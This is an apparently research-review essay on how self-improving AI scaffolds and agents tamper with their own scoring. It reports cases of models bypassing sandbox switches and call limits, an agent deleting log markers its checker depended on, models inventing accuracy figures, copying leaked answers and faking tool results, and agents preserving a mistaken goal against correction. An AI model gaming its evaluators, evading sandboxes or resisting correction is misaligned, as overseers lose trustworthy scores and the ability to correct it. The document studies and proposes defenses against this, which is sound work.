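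*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares agents that judge changes to their utility functions in different ways. Each action in the model consists of something the agent does in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. To keep its current function, the agent selects it again. The agent can make any change at any time, which is unrealistic, but an agent that makes only safe changes under these conditions should also do so when it has fewer options.

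Let $u_t$ be the utility function at the present time $t$, and $h_k$ the history of actions and observations up to step $k$. All utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives later steps less weight. The value of an action to each kind of agent is:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\left[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\left[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\right]$$

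$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{changed}}\left[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\right]$$

The formulas differ in two places. The hedonistic agent values each future step by the utility function it will have at that step, while the other two agents use their present one throughout. The label on $\mathbb{E}$ shows how the agent predicts its own behaviour. "Same" means that it expects to keep following its present policy, its rule for choosing actions, however it modifies itself. "Changed" means that it accounts for how a modification will alter its later actions.

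| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Foresees its changed behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | No | Changing to a constant 1 is optimal |
| Ignorant | The present one | No | Indifferent to modifications, including harmful ones |
| Realistic | The present one | Yes | Makes only harmless modifications |

The discounted sum of utilities between 0 and 1 is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 if $\gamma$ is 0.9. A hedonistic agent that changes its utility function to the constant 1 gets this maximum whatever happens in the world. This is true even if the agent correctly predicts how its behaviour will change, so foresight doesn't help when the new score is used to judge the change.

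Everitt and colleagues prove that, for the ignorant agent, two policies have the same value if they differ only in one self-modification. They assume that neither the policies nor the utility function depends on the record of past modifications. The agent therefore has no reason either to damage itself or to avoid doing so, and it may damage itself by accident.

The theorem about the realistic agent assumes that the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic formula, and that past modifications affect neither the agent's original utility function nor its beliefs about the world. Under these assumptions, whatever the agent has turned itself into will choose, at every later step, an action that is as good by the original utility function as the one the first policy would have chosen. The proof goes step by step. If a successor would act worse in some situation the agent thinks possible,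 the agent predicts the loss and counts it by its present utility function. Creating that successor is therefore worth less than staying the same, so an optimal agent would not do it. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that sets its utility function to 1. The hedonistic agent would use the command, but the realistic agent would not, because doing so would leave its future self with no reason to win games. Hibbard had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that at least one optimal policy leaves the utility function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues' later theorem is stronger because it rules out harmful changes under every optimal policy.

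All of this assumes that the original utility function is good. If it is wrong and the designers want to correct it, the realistic agent will resist.

### Preserving a goal and accepting corrections

The informal argument behind these theorems comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). In the transcript of a talk on that paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books. If a modification gave it the goal of burning books, it would work against its original goal from then on. The modification is a disaster when judged by the agent's present goal, so the agent has a reason to protect that goal.

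Omohundro also lists three exceptions, in which an agent might change its utility function. The function could refer to itself, for example by rewarding the time during which the stored function has the value zero. A very large function might take up so much storage that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. In a conflict, an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show this to its opponents as a deterrent, an exception Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. Haggstrom (2020) describes a paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy on similar strategic reasons. In one example, a system that only wants paperclips gives equal weight to its programmers' wishes so that they will not switch it off, because it expects to make more paperclips that way. In all these cases the agent still judges the change by its old utility function.

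Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, turned judging by the present function into a design principle, current-reward optimization, and traced it back to Schmidhuber. An ordinary learning agent tries to maximize the reward it will observe, computed by whatever reward function is running at the time. Let $S_i$ be the state of the world at step $i$ and $\Theta_i$ the reward function running at that step. At step $k$, the principle replaces the first of these sums with the second:

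$$\sum_{i>k} R(S_i;\Theta_i) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{i>k} R(S_i;\Theta_k)$$

The agent then gains nothing directly from changing a future reward function, because $\Theta_k$ evaluates the future. The change may still matter, since a different reward function would make the agent act differently later. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. Walking past a user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain tiles flips the two rewards.

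An ordinary learning agent makes both rewards positive and collects everything. A current-reward agent that plans for its own changed behaviour avoids both the tiles and the user and keeps gathering rocks. Like the realistic agent, it preserves a mistaken reward function. A current-reward agent that plans as if its reward function would never change has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and then gathers diamonds.

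The guarantee for the second current-reward agent holds only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's own actions and rewards depend only on the state of the world. Shulman's deterrent breaks the first condition, because other agents react to the function itself, and the self-referring utility function breaks the second. The agent that plans for its changed behaviour also needs a reward function that reveals nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change the function just to see how the user reacts.

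A scaffold optimizer with a fixed external scorer can get the benefit of the second agent more simply. People can correct the scorer between runs whatever the system would prefer, as long as the system really has no access to it.

### False evidence under an unchanged utility function

An agent can make its score meaningless without changing its utility function by altering the function's inputs. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. A learning agent whose reward is part of its observations can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

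They also estimate when the agent would start using it. Let $P$ be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that such a box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than $P$ per step. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, since the reward can't exceed 1 even if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

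$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.60, the threshold is about 0.71. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to be as sure as it needs to be, and present this as an argument rather than a full proof.

They add in a footnote that the Gödel machine would not prevent the use of the box. Its hardware protects the part of memory where inputs arrive, so a rewrite cannot overwrite the reward there. But the machine could alter the source of those inputs, and its utility function counts any reward that arrives, whatever its source. A rewrite that used the box would then score higher under the old utility function and could pass the test. The theorem about the realistic agent has the same gap. The agent will not set its utility function to 1, but Everitt and colleagues note that it might still alter the chess program to report wins.

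Omohundro's remedy is to state the goal in terms of the world. A chess robot whose goal is to maximize the number in a register that counts its wins can simply increase the number, but changing the register achieves nothing if the robot's goal is to win games. Hibbard proposes a way to do this for an agent that has to learn about the world first. The agent builds a model of its environment from its observations and calculates utility from the model. He compares this to his concern for his dogs, which are out of sight in the kitchen. He cares how they are, which he infers from what he knows, so a pleasant illusion would be no use to him. Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples, not a general proof.

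A scorer for scaffolds seldom has such a model. It calculates the score from files and printed results, which serve as evidence of what happened. Using the old scorer protects the scoring rule, but not those files and results.

### A toy case

Suppose the current bug-repair scaffold repairs 60% of programs and the search produces two new versions. Version A repairs 66%. Version B repairs 55% and edits the scorer to return 1.00. The old scorer in the table is a clean copy that neither version can change.

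| Version | True score | Reported by the old scorer | Reported by the version's own scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The old scorer selects A, which is a real gain of six points. If each version's own scorer scores it, B wins, and the records show a 40-point rise even though the scaffold is five points worse.

The damage continues after the first round because B's descendants inherit its scorer. A descendant that repairs 70% of programs and one that repairs 20% both score 1.00, so the search has to choose between them by chance or by a tie-breaking rule. The search won't recover by itself, because if the descendant that repairs 70% restored the original scorer, it would score 0.70 and lose to all the others.

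Running B's scorer on the current scaffold would expose this edit. The scorer would return 1.00 for that scaffold too, showing that the whole apparent gain of 0.40 came from the change of scorer. But an edit that made the scorer return 1.00 only for B and its descendants would pass this check.

Using the old scorer for only one round is not enough. Suppose versions A and C both repair 66% of programs, but C also contains an edit to the scorer that takes effect in the next round. The old scorer gives them the same score, so the search may keep C and adopt its scorer, which would make the scores meaningless one round later. The search would then be like the ignorant agent, which judges a modification by its present utility function but does not account for what the modification will do afterwards. STOP avoids this by using the same meta-utility in every round.

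The old scorer can also fail to reward an improvement. Suppose a version D leaves the scaffold alone and corrects a mistake in the scorer, such as a test that accepts a wrong repair. The old scorer gives D 0.60, the same as the current version, so D gains no advantage in the search. If the mistake had inflated the score, D's own scorer would give it less than 0.60, and D would lose to the current version's 0.60. Neither score can show that D's scorer is better than the old one and that B's is worse, so the comparison requires people or an anchor. An anchor of correct and incorrect repairs would show that B's scorer is worse, because B's scorer accepts everything. It would also show that D's is better than the old one if the anchor included mistakes of the kind that D corrects.

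### Choosing a high score and being selected for one

The theorems concern an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions and chooses the one with the highest expected utility. A scaffold optimizer runs the versions that a language model proposes and keeps those with high reported scores. This doesn't require an agent that aims for a high score, so version B could even be an accident. For instance, while tidying the error handling, the model might write code that awards full marks whenever a test crashes, and a scaffold that crashed often would then get a high score.

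If each version's own scorer judges it, even very rare accidents are enough. Suppose one proposal in a thousand makes the scorer report 1.00, independently of the others. The chance that this happens at least once in $n$ proposals is

$$1 - (1-0.001)^n$$

which is 63% for 1,000 proposals and 95% for 3,000. Once it has happened, no honest version can beat it. A model that is ten times less likely to make such an edit would need about ten times as many proposals to reach the same risk.

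The result about realistic agents doesn't show that a self-improving scaffold is safe. Even if the language model had exactly the right goal and would never deliberately alter the scorer, the search could keep an alteration that the model made by mistake. The result about hedonistic agents also doesn't show that language models have the goal of setting their scores to 1, because a loop that uses each version's own scorer to decide whether to keep that version can behave like a hedonistic agent even though no part of it is one.

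The model's goals still matter because they affect which edits it proposes. A model that tries to raise the reported score by any means will propose edits like B's more often than one that tries to repair programs. A designer could also add some real choice by asking a model to review every change to the scorer. How well this worked would depend on how many bad changes the reviewer missed over a long search.

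The Gödel machine and the realistic agent also differ from a scaffold optimizer in when they evaluate a change. They evaluate it before making it, using the old utility function and a prediction or proof. A scaffold optimizer usually has to run the new version to evaluate it, and if that version has write access to the old scorer, it can change the scorer before the evaluation is finished. Whether an ideal agent judges by the old score depends only on how it makes decisions, but for a scaffold optimizer it also depends on where the scoring code runs and what can write to it.

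The idealized agents also look much further ahead. Schmidhuber's proof covers every later rewrite, and the realistic agent counts all the future actions of its successors. A benchmark score covers only one version's work on one set of tasks. The search therefore cannot detect that version C will ruin the next round, so the designer has to prevent it in advance. Keeping the scorer fixed does this without any prediction, but it also excludes good changes like D's.

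### Why a fixed score does not guarantee maximization

A scorer supplies numbers, but some other code has to decide that higher numbers are better. In STOP that code is inside the improver, and the model can rewrite it. Zelikman and colleagues discuss what this could lead to in connection with their recursive utility $u^\lambda$. With probability $\lambda$ it gives a maximizer $M$ its average score on ordinary tasks, $\tilde u(M)$, and otherwise it scores the new maximizer that $M$ writes, $M(u^\lambda)$. The expected score is therefore

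$$\mathbb{E}\,u^\lambda(M) = \lambda\,\tilde u(M) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\,u^\lambda\big(M(u^\lambda)\big)$$

Repeated self-improvement might end at a fixed point, a program $M_*$ that returns itself when asked to improve itself, so that $M_*(u^\lambda) = M_*$. Zelikman and colleagues compare it to a quine, a program that prints its own source code. They warn that it "may equally well be a minimizer" as a program so good that it can find nothing better.

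The equation shows why. If $M_*$ returns itself, the same expected score appears on both sides. Solving for it gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,u^\lambda(M_*) = \tilde u(M_*)$$

A self-reproducing program's recursive score therefore equals its ordinary score, whether that is 0.95 or 0.05, so the fact that a program reproduces itself is not evidence that it is good.

A perfect minimizer, which always returns the solution with the lowest score, can meet the condition just as well as a perfect maximizer. It gives the worst possible answers to ordinary tasks, and when its task is $u^\lambda$, it returns a program with the lowest recursive score. No program scores lower than one that always gives the worst answers and writes the worst successors. The minimizer is such a program, so it can return its own code. The same argument, reversed, applies to the perfect maximizer.

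In real code, an improver that seeks high scores can be very close to one that seeks low scores. One improver that GPT-4 wrote in the STOP experiments adds a new solution to its list only if it scores higher than an earlier one. It then sorts the list by score in descending order, keeps the first three, and returns the top one. Reversing both the comparison and the sorting order would make it collect worse and worse solutions and return the worst, even though the utility function would be unchanged and every score would be correct. In the toy case, such an improver would use the old scorer's correct scores and choose B because 0.55 is the lowest.

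In STOP, a minimizer would normally lose to the other candidates. If one were selected, for example because every other proposal crashed, it would choose the next improver by the same reversed rule. The Gödel machine has some protection against this because it may change its test for rewrites only with a proof. A simpler protection for STOP would be a fixed rule in the outer loop that replaces an improver only if the new one has a higher meta-utility. The rule would sometimes make mistakes because the meta-utility is noisy, but a minimizer could take over only with a lucky score.

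## Whether keeping the scoring code outside keeps the score honest

STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents all keep their scoring code outside the region that the system can edit. Researchers have still found faults in the scoring of each one, none of which involved a change to the scoring code. Usually the system could reach something else that the score depended on, such as a call limit, the log that a checker read or a copy of the answers. In one case, the scoring code itself contained a mistake that an ordinary program could trigger by accident.

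### Limits inside the editable code

While STOP's call limits were still part of the seed improver's prompt, the model often left them out when it revised the improver. Zelikman and colleagues report that its stated reason was simplification. Most early programs stayed within the limits anyway, but nothing strictly enforced them, so the search came to favour programs that exceeded them.

Extra attempts can raise a score a lot. Suppose one attempted repair in ten works, and a program can recognize a working repair by running the tests. With six attempts, it succeeds 47% of the time, since $1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47$. With thirty attempts, it succeeds 96% of the time. Both scores would be accurate, even though the program uses the same search strategy each time.

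Stricter enforcement did not fully solve the problem. The improver receives the language model as an object that tracks its own allowance, and in at least one proposal the model tried to create a new object with a larger allowance. The object exists inside the program the improver is running, so its limit is only partly external. A counter on the server that answers the calls would be harder to bypass.

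### The sandbox switch

In a separate test, Zelikman and colleagues added a sandbox to the code that evaluates candidates. The seed improver set a switch to turn the sandbox on each time it called this code, so the model could change the switch when it rewrote the improver. They collected 10,000 independent rewrites of the seed from each of two models, then repeated the test with a comment next to the switch warning against changing it. The table gives the share of rewrites that appeared to bypass the sandbox.

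| Model | No warning | Warning beside the switch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42% | 0.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12% | 0.17% |

The warning had no significant effect on either model. The rates were slightly higher with it, but a difference of four programs for GPT-4 and five for GPT-3.5 could easily be chance. The test was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

Zelikman and colleagues checked for bypasses only by searching the text of each program for two phrases, one that turns the switch off and one that is Python's general command for running text as code. They did not run any of the programs. The true rates could be higher or lower than reported, because the search would count a program that contained one of the phrases in a line that never runs and would miss a program that avoided the sandbox without using either phrase.

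The model's plans did not mention any harmful purpose and usually gave efficiency as the reason for removing the sandbox. One program ran all the candidates outside the sandbox to rank them quickly, then ran the best few again inside it. The second run provided no protection, since a harmful candidate could already have deleted files during the first.

A rate of 0.42% is low for a single request, but a search makes many requests. If each proposal carried this risk independently, 200 proposals would include at least one bypass 57% of the time. Both models date from 2023, so the exact rates are of little use today. Two models are also too few to show that more capable models produce bypasses more often.

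A sandbox keeps candidates away from the rest of the computer, including any scoring files stored there. Once a candidate has run outside the sandbox, people can no longer assume that those files are intact. The score may still be correct, because a repair program may fix as many bugs outside the sandbox as it would inside.

### An accuracy of more than 1000%

A program could get an impossible accuracy in STOP's parity task without access to the scorer, by returning its predictions in an unexpected arrangement. This made the numerical library compare every prediction with every label. The final version of the task has 20 test strings, so there are 400 comparisons, and about 200 match by chance. Dividing 200 by 20 gives an accuracy of 10, or 1000%.

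The number has almost nothing to do with whether the predictions are right. Let $p$ be the share of predictions that are 1, and $q$ the share of labels that are 1. Then

$$\text{reported accuracy} = \frac{400\,\big[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big]}{20} = 20\,\big[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big]$$

Only the shares appear in the formula, so shuffling the predictions would not change the score. If 12 of the 20 labels are 1, a program that gets every label right has $p = q = 0.6$ and scores 10.4. A program that always answers 1 has $p = 1$ and scores 12, so it ranks above the perfect one.

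An error of this size would dominate the meta-utility, which in STOP's main experiment is an average over five trials. If an improver produced programs with 60% accuracy in four trials and a misshapen answer that scored 10 in the fifth, its meta-utility would be $(4 \times 0.6 + 10)/5 = 2.48$. An improver that always produced perfect programs would get 1.

NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators of AI models that scoring functions "must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming or subversion". STOP's scorer failed to capture the evaluator's intent even though nothing had subverted it, so protecting the file from changes would not have corrected the mistake.

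Zelikman and colleagues corrected the error by flattening both sets of numbers into simple lists before comparing them. The printed scoring code for a related task, parity without noise, still lacks this step, but the printed scorers do not always match the real code. Their best average on that task was 81.7%, so the published results show no sign of the error.

This mistake was easy to notice because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. In their theoretical analysis, Zelikman and colleagues assume that scores lie between 0 and 1, and a line of code rejecting scores outside this range would have caught the mistake immediately. A mistake that raised the score from 61% to 75% would have passed that check and looked like an improvement.

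### A checker that relied on the agent's own log

Zhang and colleagues found a different problem when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind its agents. When its input became very long, the model sometimes imitated using a tool. For example, instead of running a project's tests, it wrote out a command and an invented report that all six tests had passed.

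To detect faked tool calls, the agent's code placed special markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. A checking function then searched the model's plain text for those markers. If it found one, the model had imitated a tool call without making it. The agents could not see the checking functions while modifying themselves.

Each agent worked on three programming tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for avoiding imitated tool calls. If it avoided them, it could earn a second point for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

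The search ran for 150 rounds and produced two promising agents. One scored 1.67, which it could have reached with full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors first made the log show more clearly when the model was imitating a tool, then tried various remedies, such as deleting an imitated call from the model's text after checking that no tool had run.

The other agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. It had been instructed not to change the markers, but its code stopped writing them. The code recorded tool calls in a new format instead, which a code comment described as a switch to structured records. With no markers in the log, the model had none to copy, so the checker could find nothing wrong.

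The checker was outside the editable region, but it relied on markers written by the agent's code, which was inside. If the checker found no markers in the model's text, it concluded that the model had not imitated any tools. That inference is valid only while the agent's code writes the markers. After the change removed them, the checker could give a score of 2.0 even if the model was still inventing results. Removing the markers counts as score tampering, even if the model only meant to tidy the code, because the log is one of the scorer's inputs.

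People could make such a checker more reliable without moving it by having the computer that runs the tools keep its own record of every call, or by adding a known fake to the log and confirming that the checker finds it. Zhang and colleagues discovered the problem by examining what the agent had changed. This was practical for a perfect score that came from two modifications, but it would take much longer for a small gain after many generations of modifications.

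The agent that hacked the score needed only two changes and scored higher than the honest agent, which shows that a search can find a false solution more easily than a real one. The experiment produced only one clear case of hacking, in one run, so it does not show how often hacking occurs.

### Answers left in the repository

The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents both used Polyglot, a programming benchmark that gives an agent an unfinished program and a description of what the program should do. The tests and a reference solution are supposed to stay hidden until scoring. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that Hyperagents had accidentally left the tests and solution within the agent's reach.

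The current files in the agent's repository did not include the tests or the solution, but the repository's history did, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered them from there in some preliminary runs. Roesner and Kohno found the same fault in the code of the original Darwin Gödel Machine. They reported the leak to the Hyperagents developers, who confirmed it and the proposed fix of removing the history from the agent's working environment.

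With the leak, the scorer would still correctly record that a copied solution passes the tests, but the score would measure a mix of how well the agent programs and how well it finds answers. Write protection would not prevent this, because the agent only has to read the answers.

The leak probably had little effect on the published results. The earlier experiments used older models, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Roesner and Kohno think they may not have exploited it. The final scores on Polyglot, 26.7% for Hyperagents and 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, are also far below what an agent would get by regularly copying the reference solutions, though occasional copying is still possible.

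*BenchShield* (2026), a study of scoring weaknesses in agent benchmarks, distinguishes between a weakness that a task exposes and evidence that an agent used it. The leak illustrates why both matter. It was already there when the older models ran, but Roesner and Kohno saw an agent use it only after they switched to a newer model. A team that replaces the model in an existing system can therefore turn a harmless mistake into a harmful one without changing the scorer.

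### Whether to show the system its scorer

Hiding the checking functions in the Darwin Gödel Machine helped somewhat. Zhang and colleagues found that agents hacked the objective more often when the functions were visible, but did not give rates. STOP, however, seems to be evidence for leaving the scoring code visible, since the model made substantial improvements more often when it could read the code.

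The two findings are compatible because the visible code had a different purpose in each system. STOP's scoring code described the task, which helps a model write a good program. The Darwin Gödel Machine's checking functions showed how people would detect a fault, which an agent does not need to know to stop inventing tool results. A designer can therefore describe the task in full and keep the detection method private.

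This separation is harder when the same code does both jobs, as tests often do. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered performance on honest tasks. Hiding a checker also does not hide everything it depends on. The agent that removed the markers could not see the checking functions, but it could see the markers and had instructions about them.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides more recent evidence on both sides. Thaman gave 13 language models multi-step tasks, such as searching a large log or training a small prediction model. Each task had an honest solution, but the models were free to take shortcuts. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its submission and found that it checked only for a report in the right format and a model file. It then submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file.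 The submission passed, and only a separate calculation on hidden data revealed that the figures were false.

Other results from the same benchmark suggest that hidden criteria can encourage shortcuts. When Thaman linked the tasks into chains, models took few shortcuts in short chains, but the shortcut rate rose sharply when the chains reached five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data or limits the agent cannot see, so the agent can no longer confirm that its work is good enough. Thaman suggests that this uncertainty makes a shortcut more attractive. Longer chains are also harder, but the shortcut rate levelled off at six and seven steps, which supports Thaman's explanation over one based on length alone.

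Keeping the scoring criteria secret gives the agent less information to exploit, but also less to guide honest work. Letting the agent practice on tasks with visible tests, then scoring it on different hidden tasks, would keep some of the benefits of both secrecy and visibility.

### What locking the evaluator achieves

The cases so far were discovered because someone noticed something odd. Atinafu and Cohen instead measured the effect of protecting the evaluator under controlled conditions. They used scripted attacks to test what was possible in each of four arrangements. In a second set of runs, they observed what agents did without being told to attack. These agents received an ordinary instruction to improve a machine-learning program's score and could edit any file, including the evaluation script.

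The agents tried to change the evaluation in half of the runs. When they could edit the evaluation script, these attempts succeeded, and the reported scores were often well above the true ones. No attempt succeeded when Atinafu and Cohen locked the evaluator by calculating the score from clean copies outside the workspace. The agents made no recorded attempts to read the test data during training.

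The fall from 50% to zero follows largely from the design; the agents did not become more honest. With a locked evaluator, the system discards the score reported by the agent's script and uses the trusted result, so editing the script cannot affect the score. The result is still useful because it confirms that a simple measure is enough against this kind of edit, at least if the agent cannot attack the operating system.

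The figure of 50% is much less informative. Atinafu and Cohen counted any change to the evaluation script or to how it reports the score as an attempt, whatever the agent's reason. The rate was also 50% for each language model, and each ran two agent designs equally often, so one design may have edited the evaluation every time and the other never. If so, the figure would mainly reflect how people set up the agents. The models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a version of Qwen with 7 billion, both tiny by current standards.

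For each model and arrangement, Atinafu and Cohen also ran 120 control episodes in which the agent changed nothing. In the arrangement with everything open, the reported score still differed from the trusted one in seven episodes for TinyLlama and four for Qwen. A mismatch alone therefore does not prove tampering, and they labelled these cases inconclusive. Their detectors raised no false alarms in the control episodes.

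Locking increased the median running time by about 25% to 31% with agents that edited the workspace. In the control runs, full protection added only about 2%, which suggests that the lock itself adds little time. Atinafu and Cohen attribute most of the extra time to the agents, which triggered more evaluations and therefore more trusted checks. Even a smaller increase would be noticeable in a search that already takes two weeks, but it would be better than finding out at the end that the scores are worthless.

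### Recent models and stronger protection

Thaman tested larger and newer models than Atinafu and Cohen did. Thaman separately scored whether the final answer was correct and whether the records of the run showed an exploit, since a run can be correct and still involve an exploit. In one log-searching task, OpenAI's o3 found an index of answers that the grader had left near the input files. It copied the answers in two steps, whereas searching the logs properly takes about eight. The answers were right, so a scorer that checked only the answers would have given full marks.

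The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with GPT-4o at 0.9% and o3 at 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and underlying training data as R1-Zero but less emphasis on reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. Developers' training choices therefore seem to matter a great deal, although these two models differ in more than one way. The newest models compared date from late 2025.

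Thaman then added four kinds of protection to the same tasks, first separately and then together:

| Protection | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Intermediate files contain names or codes that change in every run | 5.2% |
| The grader verifies each step | 4.4% |
| The agent can access only the files it needs | 4.1% |
| The grader and its files are out of reach, with strict format checks | 3.8% |
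| All four | 0.8% |

Putting the grader out of reach was the most effective single measure, but it only lowered the exploit rate from 6.5% to 3.8%. Only 19% of the original exploits involved tampering with evaluation code or settings, while 31% involved skipping or faking a required step. For example, an agent might make up an intermediate file instead of doing the work to produce it.

The protections worked well together. If each one had removed its share of exploits independently of the others, all four would have left

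$$6.5\% \times \frac{5.2}{6.5} \times \frac{4.4}{6.5} \times \frac{4.1}{6.5} \times \frac{3.8}{6.5} \approx 1.3\%$$

The actual rate was lower still, at 0.8%. Protection seems to have reduced task completion little, if at all. The models completed 82.8% of tasks with it and 83.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Thaman modelled the unprotected version on common practice, in which the grading script and other files about the task sit in the same workspace as the agent's work. Public benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which the Darwin Gödel Machine used, also place test files where an agent can read them.

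The best models' low exploit rates depended partly on how hard the tasks were. Thaman made harder versions with more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but the same opportunities for shortcuts. Honest solutions took a median of 23 steps, up from 12. The exploit rate rose from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable on their own, but the rate rose for all 13 models.

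Self-improving scaffolds concentrate on tasks that the current version fails. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, each parent studies the logs of its own benchmark run to decide what to change. The rates on hard tasks may therefore be a better guide for these systems than the averages, although Thaman's models worked on single tasks or chains of tasks and did not rewrite their own scaffolds.

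Thaman also expects the benefit of such protections to shrink as models find subtler exploits. People will then have to rely more on detecting the exploits that get through. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark of reward hacking in programming, compared three detection methods: extra tests hidden from the agent, a search for edits to the test files, and a language model that judges the agent's work. The judge was very good at recognizing clear cases, and the extra tests added little. Two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, also engaged in explicit reward hacking on the benchmark.

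Thaman found that models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits in that reasoning, often as a way to save time. A judge that reads the reasoning would have useful evidence in those cases, but not in the other 28%. The judge would also need a record of the run that the agent cannot edit. If the scaffold writes its own log, as it did in the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiment on imitated tool calls, a change to the scaffold can remove the evidence before the judge sees it.

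## How often self-improving systems tamper with their evaluation, and whether it accumulates

Researchers found many of the scoring faults in STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents because something looked odd, such as an accuracy above 1000% or a perfect score after only two changes. Cases found this way show what can go wrong but not how often. In their audit of harness tampering, Wang, Zhang and Shao looked systematically for edits such as two edited lines that replace a measured accuracy with 1.0. They had a language model read the published records of several self-improving systems, one iteration at a time. In three of the systems, it flagged most iterations.

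### What the audit counts

Wang and colleagues classify each harmful edit by the function of the harness that it affects and by the obligation that it breaks. There are five functions, and an edit to the bug-repair system could affect any of them:

| Function | An edit that could count as tampering |
|---|---|
| Running a version | The scaffold skips a test that it should run before returning a repair |
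| Evaluating it | The scoring script gives full marks when a test crashes |
| Selecting among versions | The controller keeps the newest version whatever its pass rate |
| Recording results | The log leaves out failed attempts |
| Passing material to later rounds | The notes for the next round describe an untested repair as tested |

The seven obligations include authorization (the code had permission to do what it did), provenance (people can trace a result to its source), completeness (nothing is missing), procedural integrity (the required steps took place) and representational fidelity (the record matches what happened). Storing 1.0 in place of the measured accuracy breaks representational fidelity. Reusing an old result as if it were new would break provenance, even if the number were correct.

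Omitting failed attempts from a log and replacing an accuracy with 1.0 each count as one finding, although only the second raises the score. The number of findings therefore measures how often the auditor saw any breach of good practice, not only score tampering.

### How reliable AI auditors are

To test possible auditors on edits whose status they already knew, Wang and colleagues took real changes that self-improving agents had made to their harnesses and inserted matched pairs of edits, one harmful and one benign. The auditors had two tasks. In classification, they decided whether a sample contained tampering and named the function and obligation involved. In localization, they read a diff, the list of changes between two versions of the code, and identified the lines that contained tampering.

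Claude Opus 5 classified edits most accurately, at 90.4%, while the weakest of the models that used only a prompt reached 53.7%. A simpler program that judged edits only by the words in the code got 56.2% right, but it missed so many harmful edits that it did worse than random guessing on F1, a measure that accounts for missed cases and false alarms. Harmful edits evidently use much the same vocabulary as harmless ones. All the auditors were worse at explaining what was wrong with an edit than at noticing that something was wrong.

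Localization is closer to what an auditor has to do in practice. The table compares three of the models.

| Auditor | Harmful edits found | Benign edits wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% |

Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Sol. Qwen, a small model, found only 48.2% of the harmful edits before its extra training. Afterwards it found far more, but it also flagged most of the benign edits, so people would have to check nearly everything again.

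Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the real runs because it cost about 3% as much as Sol. Luna may also be the better choice when most edits are harmless. In a diff with one harmful edit and ten harmless ones, Luna would raise an average of 0.75 correct alarms and 0.63 false ones, while Sol would raise 0.87 and 0.93. Sol would miss fewer harmful edits, but more than half of its alarms would be false.

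### What the auditor flagged in real runs

Wang and colleagues audited the main runs, but not the control experiments, of four self-improving systems: Meta Agent Search, the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and AFlow. They call Meta Agent Search ADAS, after the title of the paper that introduced it. AFlow searches for workflows, which are programs that organize a series of calls to a language model. Wang and colleagues added ScientistOne, an automated research system, as a borderline case because its agents change their workspaces and shared settings but do not evolve a harness.

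Such an audit is possible only if developers publish detailed records. Zhang and colleagues released the prompts, tool calls, code changes and results from Hyperagents so that others could audit them.

| System | Iterations flagged | Findings per iteration | Function with many findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Running (42%) |
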